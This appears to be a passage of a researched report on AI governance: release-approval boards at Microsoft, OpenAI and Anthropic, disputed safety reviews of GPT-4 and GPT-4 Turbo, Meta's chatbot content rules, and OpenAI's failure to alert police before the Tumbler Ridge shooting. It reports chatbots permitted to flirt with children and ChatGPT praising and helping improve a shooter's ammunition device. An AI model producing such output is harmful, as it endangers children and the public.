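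The results go to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", along with a written recommendation. The recommendation must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do, which helps guard against tests that developers have made too easy.

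The framework doesn't identify the officers or limit whom they can delegate to, so the decision could rest with somebody close to Smith and Scott or with a much more junior manager. Lawyers have no guaranteed role or veto in this part of the process. The chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews changes to the framework, and a board committee on environmental, social and public policy hears regularly from the programme's leaders. Microsoft describes board oversight in general terms and doesn't say that directors approve individual models.

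### The Deployment Safety Board

Internal committees have difficulty with a model that one company builds and another uses in its products. Microsoft and OpenAI had this problem, and their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed models before release. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) quoted OpenAI's statement that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On that description, those deployments required the board's approval, not just its advice.

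The statement left out many details, and Warren's office asked OpenAI what the threshold was, how the board reached decisions, who could veto a release and when somebody could overrule them. These details matter because a board can examine only what the companies bring to it. Engineers who regard a new version as a small update may conclude that it doesn't need another review. The later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether a model had to go to the board.

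The same letter recounts that in 2022, according to The New York Times, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then retracted the denial. The letter doesn't explain why the test went ahead, so it could have been a deliberate decision or a misunderstanding about whether a limited trial counted as deployment.

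### The three procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Safety staff, sometimes with outside experts | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who test and score the model, with outside evaluators where appropriate |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics and usually trusted outsiders | Staff who write the release recommendation |
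| Decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Can overrule | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary when marginal risk plays a major role | Board has general oversight, with no stated veto |
| Records dissent | Anonymous hotline | Criticism goes to the board and trust; separate channel for breaches of the policy | Company reporting channels, with an anonymous option |
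| Role of lawyers and policy staff | Legal department manages the compliance framework, with no vote on releases there | No stated seat or veto | A lawyer co-leads the Council, but has no stated vote on a model |
| Left unsaid | Which decisions count as "safety and security" | Who prevails if the two decision-makers disagree | Who the officers and delegates are |

### How staff can object

Anthropic's reporting channel is the most detailed. Staff can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own name. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer. The company must investigate promptly and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including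 unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

Anthropic also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure of the rules. A review of the policy's first year shows the sort of lapse that is easy to catch under such rules. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

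Many release disputes aren't about breaches. An engineer who thinks a 1% failure rate is too high has no breach to report if the policy gives no number. Anthropic addresses this by asking for criticism of its Risk Report, but that works only if the dispute concerns something in the report. Microsoft invites concerns about its frontier framework and about AI governance more generally, which is broad enough to include a bad decision that broke no rule. It also updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover AI.

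OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for concerns about AI safety and violations of law or policy. Warren's office asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one. These are good questions to ask about any such hotline, because a lack of reports could mean that staff are content, don't know about it or don't trust it.

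### Advice or a veto

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives advice, while its board committee can halt a release. Advice tends to bring disagreement into the open, because advisers can be blunt when they don't have to answer for the consequences of a delay, and because there is a record if leadership rejects a written recommendation. That record is useful only if someone above leadership reads it. Advisers who are repeatedly overruled may also start to recommend what they expect leadership to accept, much as some of the in-house lawyers Nelson and Nielsen studied softened their advice.

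When a committee can veto a launch, the argument happens earlier. Product engineers who know about the veto will try to find out beforehand what the committee wants, and the committee will usually find it easier to ask for another test than to refuse outright. Kolter's testimony fits this pattern. The model may well be safer as a result, but the record will include only the late launch and not the disagreement behind it.

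One drawback of giving lawyers a veto is that their reasons would often be privileged. Engineers might learn that a release had been vetoed but not what would change the decision, and outsiders would probably never learn either fact.

### One officer or a committee

When a single officer is accountable for releases, engineers know whom to persuade and the board knows whom to question. Anthropic's arrangement is close to this, although the chief executive shares the decision. Disputes between technical staff and the officer should be easy to see, because the officer has to approve or refuse. Disputes between departments are easier to miss, because a lawyer and a product manager may settle their differences before the officer hears of them and then present one agreed position.

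Microsoft's Council, by contrast, brings sales and engineering executives together, so somebody can point out that a proposed safeguard would disable a feature the company has already promised a customer. But a committee usually produces one decision, and a member's disagreement may be lost unless the minutes record it. Responsibility is also harder to assign if a release goes badly, because each member can say that the others agreed.

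### The chief executive or the board

Chief executives know the product and can decide quickly, but they also answer for revenue and launch dates. If safety staff report only to the chief executive, the chief executive can settle a dispute with them without the board ever knowing about it. Letting both safety staff and lawyers take concerns directly to the board solves this.

Boards are limited by their dependence on management for information. The OpenAI committee's power to halt a release would have been of little use in June 2026 if nobody had told it what the agents were doing. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism along with the Risk Report partly remedies this, because directors get more than the executives' version. Independence also matters, because a director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards has to disregard shareholders' interests when voting on safety but consider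 them when voting on most other things.

### Disputes that end with a score

Some disagreements never reach a decision-maker because a test score has already settled them. Under Microsoft's framework, a model scores medium for weapons risk if it gives "some assistance" to an expert working on a known threat, and high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general scientific education.

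Suppose testers give 20 science graduates a relevant laboratory planning task and two succeed without the model, while four out of another 20 succeed with it. One engineer notes that the success rate doubled. Another says, correctly, that a difference this small could easily be chance. If the second engineer's view prevails and the model scores medium, it does not get the further review that a high score requires. The executives may receive only a medium score and a recommendation to release, with no sign that the score was disputed. Microsoft requires testers to record concerns about whether an evaluation is valid, but the first engineer's objection would stay on file only if someone recorded it as one of those concerns.

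## Can a lawyer's approval stand in for a safety review?

A model never reaches a safety committee if someone decides beforehand that it doesn't need a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, its chief executive, falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need one.

### Murati's testimony

Murati testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. On May 6, 2026, the court watched a video of her deposition, sworn testimony taken before the trial. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer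 asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered, "No."

Murati had put the question to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. By her account, it was reviewed only because she stepped in. Other accounts identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023.

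Murati had wider doubts about Altman by then. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always". She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But she also criticised the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, and called her complaints about him "completely management related".

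Her testimony does not establish what Kwon had told Altman. Kwon might have thought a review was necessary, given no opinion, or given a qualified answer that Altman simplified.

### Three witnesses, one source

Two other people have given evidence about the episode, but both may have learned of it from Murati. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo in 2023 with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about that section. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that every screenshot in it came from Murati, that Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about the matter, and that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

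Eddy also asked whether Sutskever was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever couldn't remember. If Kwon had already moved to another job, someone else in the legal department could have advised Altman without Kwon's knowledge.

The memo still shows that Murati had made the complaint by 2023, before she had a competing company, so she can't have invented it later to hurt a rival.

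Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who received the memo, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's view. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms, reports her as saying that the lawyers exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review before a launch in India. This seems to merge two events, since the disputed test in India involved GPT-4 and took place in 2022. The mistake could be McCauley's or the reporter's. Either way, her testimony adds little to Murati's about what the lawyers said.

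### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman took the stand on May 12 and rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He attributed his conflict with the directors partly to "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive them (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*). When Musk's lawyer confronted him with McCauley's claim that he had created a toxic culture of lying, he replied that he had not heard her testimony (Harrison Dupré, *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*).

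None of these answers includes Altman's version of the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. Eddy's questions to Sutskever suggest how OpenAI might defend Altman. She asked whether Sutskever knew if Altman had supported or opposed sending the model to the board, and Sutskever conceded that he had only thought he knew. Altman may not have objected to a review and may only have passed on what he believed was the legal position.

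The trial did not settle what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case, WMOT (2026) reported. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but according to Fortune (2026) the judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Even a verdict for Musk might have left the question open, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the jury could have decided that without working out what Kwon said.

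### The GPT-4 features and the test in India

OpenAI's directors had already had trouble finding out what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Most of what the public knows about this comes from Hagey.

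Altman also did not tell the directors about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. According to Windows Central, one of them found out from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Accounts differ on Altman's part in the test itself. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, says Altman let Microsoft bypass the review, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for failing to tell the directors. All three accounts rely on Hagey, so their agreement on other details doesn't confirm those details.

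At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, about complaints that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without going through the safety review. Schizer said it was "a big problem" if a chief executive withheld such information from the board. He was assessing conduct that other witnesses had described, so his opinion is not evidence that it happened.

The directors could have checked the claim about the three features by asking the safety board for its decisions. They had no chance to do the same for the Indian test because nobody had told them about it.

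### Why a legal opinion ends the argument

Altman could have argued openly that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. Thezvi, a harsh critic of his, thinks skipping it would not have been crazy, but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion. Murati could have answered an argument about the model with test results, but her only way to dispute a legal opinion was to ask the lawyer.

Few engineers can evaluate legal advice, and many never see it. Lawyers often give it orally, and companies limit who reads the written version because sharing it widely can endanger attorney-client privilege. Engineers may get only a one-sentence summary from a manager, without the lawyer's qualifications. The manager can easily shorten "Our agreement with Microsoft probably doesn't require a review if this is just a cheaper GPT-4" to "legal says we don't need one".

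Engineers have a motive to accept a lawyer's approval in place of a safety review. If they skip the review and the model causes harm, they can blame the lawyers instead of having to defend their own judgment. The lawyers may not know that anyone is relying on them for this.

But the question was only partly legal. According to Microsoft, the board's capability thresholds applied before a model's first release or later deployment. A lawyer can interpret that rule and decide, for example, whether a new version of an approved model counts as a first release. But whether the new version crosses a threshold depends on what it can do, which the lawyer has to learn from the engineers.

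Suppose engineers tell a lawyer that a new model is a cheaper version of the old one, and the lawyer replies that, on those facts, it needs no review. A week later, a test shows that the new model writes much better malware than the old one. The advice no longer applies, but a product manager who never saw the facts it was based on may keep citing it.

Counsel would also have been interpreting the companies' own promise rather than applying law in the usual sense. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation would have required them. An opinion that the promise didn't cover GPT-4 Turbo would not have helped Murati judge whether the model was safe.

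### What asking Kwon achieved

When the two accounts differed, Murati could take the cautious option without working out who was right. At worst, OpenAI would lose some time on an unnecessary review. If she had accepted Altman's report and it was wrong, the company could have released a model without the safety board review it should have had.

Her rank made this much easier, because a chief technology officer can call the company's top lawyer and get a model reviewed. A junior engineer might not know which lawyer had given the advice, and asking would look like accusing the chief executive of lying.

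The directors do not seem to have repeated her check. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to the people named in his memo. The memo contained many other complaints, but one phone call might have confirmed or weakened this serious accusation before the directors voted to fire Altman.

A company could make Murati's check routine by requiring the lawyer, instead of a manager, to tell the safety reviewers when a model is exempt. The lawyer would list the facts behind the exemption but leave out the legal reasoning to protect privilege. An engineer who saw "same capabilities as the previous version" on the list could object that the malware results had changed. But lawyers who have to sign every exemption may start refusing harmless ones, and the reviewers would then spend their time on trivial updates.

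### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, gives examples of what the standards allowed.

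| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation, and praise of a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False information | An article falsely claiming that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a disclaimer | The same article without a disclaimer |
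| Violence | Images of elderly people being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged and declined to provide the updated document.

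The standards separated praise of a child's looks from descriptions of a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone must have thought about where to draw that line, so it is hard to see it as an accident. An error is still possible in a document of that length, since reviewers may have approved it without reading every example, or somebody may have added examples after the approval.

How the document framed the question may explain more. It defined which outputs were acceptable, and stated that these were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A lawyer reviewing a rule on those terms can approve it if no law clearly forbids the output. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the law on AI-generated content was unsettled, but that a platform's producing offensive material itself was "morally, ethically and technically" different from allowing users to post it. Lawyers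 and policy staff used to moderating users' posts could easily miss that difference. The standards were stricter about a more familiar source of liability, barring the chatbot from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with words such as "I recommend".

Each department may also have assumed that another had considered the children, as happened with privacy at the companies Waldman studied. It isn't publicly known who read the passages. The reported list of approvers doesn't include child-safety specialists, though some may have worked in the departments that signed off.

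In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how the company added and approved the examples, and whether its red-teaming staff used the document. If they did, a tester who saw a chatbot flirting with a child would have looked up the rule and marked the reply as acceptable. The approved standard would then have kept red teaming, the test most likely to expose the problem, from flagging it.

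Markey urged Meta to stop minors from using its chatbots altogether. In January 2026 the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls.

Murati's method would not have helped here, because an employee who asked Meta's legal department whether it had approved the standards would presumably have heard that it had. The employee would have had to ask what the lawyers thought of the specific rule on children, and why.

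### "All lawful uses"

A contract that permits all lawful uses leaves even more to lawyers, because the customer's lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to accept such terms. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

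OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in late February. The contract allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, but OpenAI said it would run them only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, who led its national security partnerships, argued publicly that how a model is deployed matters more than contract language, since a customer can't build a cloud-only model directly into a weapon.

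Amodei disagreed in a memo to Anthropic staff that later leaked. He argued that safeguards of this kind were mostly theatre, because a model often can't tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or where the data it is analysing came from. Although Amodei is a scientist, he was putting more weight on the contract than the national security executive, who was relying more on the engineering. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

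Some OpenAI staff objected too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. By then Altman had admitted rushing the announcement, and OpenAI had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

That wording depends heavily on the word "intentional". An analyst might upload a foreign phone database that happens to include thousands of Americans and ask the model to map everyone's contacts. The contract might not forbid this, because the analyst wasn't trying to monitor Americans. A classifier could stop it only if something in the data showed that those people were American.

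## When should a company report a dangerous user to the police?

After a launch, the same groups have to decide what to do about individual users. When someone describes a shooting to a chatbot, the company can leave the account alone, ban it or report the user to the police. The investigators who read the conversation worry about the people this user might attack. In-house counsel also have to think about users who were only writing a thriller or raging about a boss, and who would get a visit from the police if the company reported them.

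### The summer 2025 meeting

OpenAI staff met in summer 2025 to set criteria for reporting users to the police, and they disagreed. People from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases, according to *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* (Wells, Wall Street Journal, May 2026). OpenAI usually made 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigators wanted more. The legal team stressed users' privacy and the harm that over-reporting can do.

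The account comes from unnamed sources. The lawyers needed the company's consent to give their side, so the public probably knows less about their reasons than about the investigators' reasons.

Going through real cases can reveal where people disagree. People who all support reporting "credible threats" may still split over a teenager who names a school but has no gun. OpenAI also had little experience to learn from. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators had earlier looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but had not searched conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

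According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's public rule in 2025 was that it might report users to the police if they posed an imminent threat to others. It did not automatically report users who expressed suicidal intent, out of respect for their privacy. This distinction is hard to apply to someone who plans to die while attacking other people.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a case is referred to the police. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

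Reporting criteria help only when someone reads the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it reviews. A company in that position might prevent more violence by hiring reviewers than by changing its criteria.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to a later lawsuit, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

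It is unclear who made that decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the group of employees decided against a referral. Christian (2026), in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, also cites the Journal's reporting, but writes that employees recommended a warning and the company's leaders decided against it. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the sources' claims, and said the conversations had not met the company's criteria, which The Decoder quotes as requiring a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Christian mentions what the lawyers advised.

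Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the shooting. The company was relying on the ban to keep her off ChatGPT, so the case involved an engineering failure as well as a dispute about policy. A referral in June would at least have given the police her name, whatever she did with ChatGPT afterwards.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once it learned of the attack.

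OpenAI's government affairs staff had to explain the decision to Canadian ministers. Its head of policy, Chan Park, and six other representatives attended a meeting in February. Afterward, the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if the company didn't do so very quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for reporting flagged users.

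In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Altman's letter does not make clear whether staff misapplied the threshold or correctly applied a bad one. The difference matters inside the company because a bad threshold would be a fault in the criteria that lawyers, policy staff and investigators had worked on together, rather than in a single decision.

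### The lawsuits so far

The families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing the company of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On September 2, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

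The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable. He is not a neutral witness to the talks, since he announced at the same time that the province intended to join the litigation, and the province has since sued.

OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company cited the location of witnesses and records, and British Columbia's interest in policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The list suggests that OpenAI may also argue that other institutions missed chances to stop the attack.

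In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons to seal the chat logs, and ordered the release of most of them on December 8. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release excludes conversations about making weapons and explosives while the two sides work out a narrower proposal for sealing them.

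OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing RCMP investigation. But the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley also refused the plaintiffs' own request to redact possible sexual content. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

Anyone judging the referral decision will need to know when each conversation took place and on which account. Some of the logs may look damning. Mother Jones, a US magazine, reported this autumn that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer as "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. Staff debating the case in June 2025 could not have read what she wrote in December. The later chats are still relevant to whether OpenAI should have caught the second account and whether ChatGPT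 helped her.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent. Corley's ruling settles only who may read the logs.

### Did public relations staff overrule the investigators?

The September complaints contain a new allegation about who made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the conversations a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team overruled them. One complaint says Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and Altman ratified it.

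That complaint makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but have no direct knowledge. The plaintiffs may have a source inside OpenAI, or they may have inferred it from the company's structure. Discovery could produce emails from June 2025, which should show who took part. The complaints do not name Lehane as a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon denied that political or public relations factors played any part. He said the investigations team and the legal department both report to him and work together on the standards for referrals.

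Kwon would know the reporting lines, so his statement is good evidence about them. It is weaker evidence about motive, because he was defending the company and his own teams against a lawsuit. He did not say who made the decision or whether Altman approved it. He was speaking in September 2026, and OpenAI may have organised the teams differently in June 2025.

If Kwon is right, the decision about Van Rootselaar stayed within the part of the company that Kwon runs. Kwon, a former general counsel, now supervises both the lawyers and the investigators, so he hears both sides and can settle an argument quickly. But an investigator who loses to the legal department then has to appeal to its former head. In the plaintiffs' account, the investigators lost to people whose job is to protect the company's image. The remedy depends on which account is right, because keeping public relations staff out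 of referral decisions would not help an investigator who was overruled by a lawyer.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the product examine these safety systems, and he wants independent regulation. His criticism applies whichever executive the investigators report to. Marple left before the Tumbler Ridge decision, so he did not witness it.

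### When the law permits a report and when it requires one

A company that wants to report a dangerous user usually can. The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law, restricts when certain online services may disclose their users' messages, but lets them disclose them to the authorities without a warrant in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI (2026) applies much the same test in its policy on government requests. It normally requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US police the content of a conversation, but may disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent such harm.

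Corley's ruling raised the possibility that the Act doesn't cover chatbots. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to seal the logs, but she found that the company hadn't shown it applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on access to court records, and another court could disagree. But if other courts adopt her view, lawyers will have one less reason to resist a referral, and users will lose a legal protection against non-emergency disclosures.

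US law requires reports in a few situations, mainly when a company finds child sexual abuse material. The company must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't have to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Staff don't need to debate whether to make these reports. But companies were still setting their own rules for threats of violence when Marple spoke in September, so the lawyers and investigators could disagree about when to report them.

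A company can also owe a duty to warn even if no statute imposes one. US courts generally don't hold people responsible for failing to stop a stranger's crime, but they make exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some allow therapists to warn without requiring it.

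Extending this duty to a chatbot company would be a big step. A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI may have only an email address and a few hours of text that could be fiction. Unlike a therapist, though, the company can search every user's words automatically. Even under California's rule for therapists, whether the duty applied would depend largely on whether the user had threatened an identifiable person. The descriptions of gun violence that the Journal's sources reported might not have been enough to trigger it.

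OpenAI is already contesting such a duty in Florida, where a woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had read and debated Van Rootselaar's conversations.

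A legal scholar who works on AI liability treats the duty to warn as an open question in a May essay in Fortune (2026), and discusses a lawsuit over Google's Gemini chatbot. The plaintiffs say Google had flagged one user's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. A jury might see those flags as 38 ignored warnings, while an engineer would first ask how many other accounts the system had flagged as often, and how many of those users had hurt anyone.

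### A thousand flagged users

The engineer asks about the base rate, the share of people in a group who are dangerous. In an invented example, automated systems flag 1,000 users for violent conversations, and two of those users will attack someone if nobody intervenes. Investigators review all 1,000. They have a 90% chance of recognising each dangerous user, and they wrongly report only 5% of the harmless ones.

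If two of 1,000 users are dangerous, and a company reports 90% of dangerous users and 5% of harmless ones, it will report on average 1.8 dangerous users and about 50 harmless ones. Only about 3.5% of its reports will be correct. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to one, so even a small error rate produces many more false reports than correct ones.

Under a stricter rule, the company might recognise only half of the dangerous users but wrongly report just 0.5% of the harmless ones. The table compares the two rules with reporting everyone.

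| Rule | Dangerous users reported (of 2) | Harmless users reported | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 50% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Looser: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Report everyone | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |

Under the looser rule, a company reports 0.8 more dangerous users and 45 more harmless people than under the strict rule, or about 56 harmless people for each extra dangerous user.

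An investigator could reasonably accept that trade. Only 3.5% of reported users would be dangerous, but that is still about 17 times the rate among all flagged users. Police already follow up many leads that turn up nothing, and a visit does far less harm than a school shooting. A company that insisted that most of its reports be correct would miss at least one of the two attackers in this example.

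A lawyer could object that, on the same figures, about 96% of the reports are wrong. Some of the 50 harmless people will be in a mental health crisis, and an encounter with armed officers could harm them. Others may live in countries where the police are dangerous. Users who hear about such cases may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. Police may also take each report less seriously if they receive 52 instead of six.

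Much depends on what the police do with a correct report. If they prevent the attack one time in four, the looser rule prevents 0.45 attacks and the strict rule 0.25. For each attack prevented, the company would report about 110 harmless people under the looser rule and 20 under the strict one. Many people would accept either number of mistaken reports to prevent a massacre, but the lawyer can fairly ask whether one in four is realistic. To check, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what happened after each report, and prevented attacks are difficult to count.

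Better investigation narrows the disagreement. If reviewers had time to read more of each user's history and cut false alarms from 5% to 1% without missing more attackers, they would report ten harmless people instead of 50, and the share of reported people who are attackers would rise to about 15%. The extra review would cost money and take staff time, and users would lose more privacy because more employees would read more private conversations.

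In the example, ten cases picked at random from the 52 reports would include nobody dangerous about two-thirds of the time. The summer 2025 meeting could therefore help staff agree on what "credible" means, but ten cases are too few to measure how often staff are wrong.

### What OpenAI changed

After the shooting, OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but changed the evidence it looks for. In its April 2026 account of its procedures, OpenAI called its referral criteria flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

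Timing is probably the most important of the three. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI flagged her account, and few people would call a threat that far off imminent. A lawyer has good reason to favor requiring imminence, since it fits the emergency exception and limits the number of reports. But an investigator may see someone slowly preparing for violence who won't name a date until it is too late to help. The revised criteria give investigators more discretion, but someone still has to decide how broadly to interpret "imminent".

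OpenAI also wrote to Canada's AI minister about its new protocols. Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter* describes the letter as a framework for evaluating threats and deciding when to contact the police. If the headline is right, the company now thinks the same conversations would justify a referral. That supports the employees who urged one in June 2025, although the people applying the new criteria already know about the shooting.

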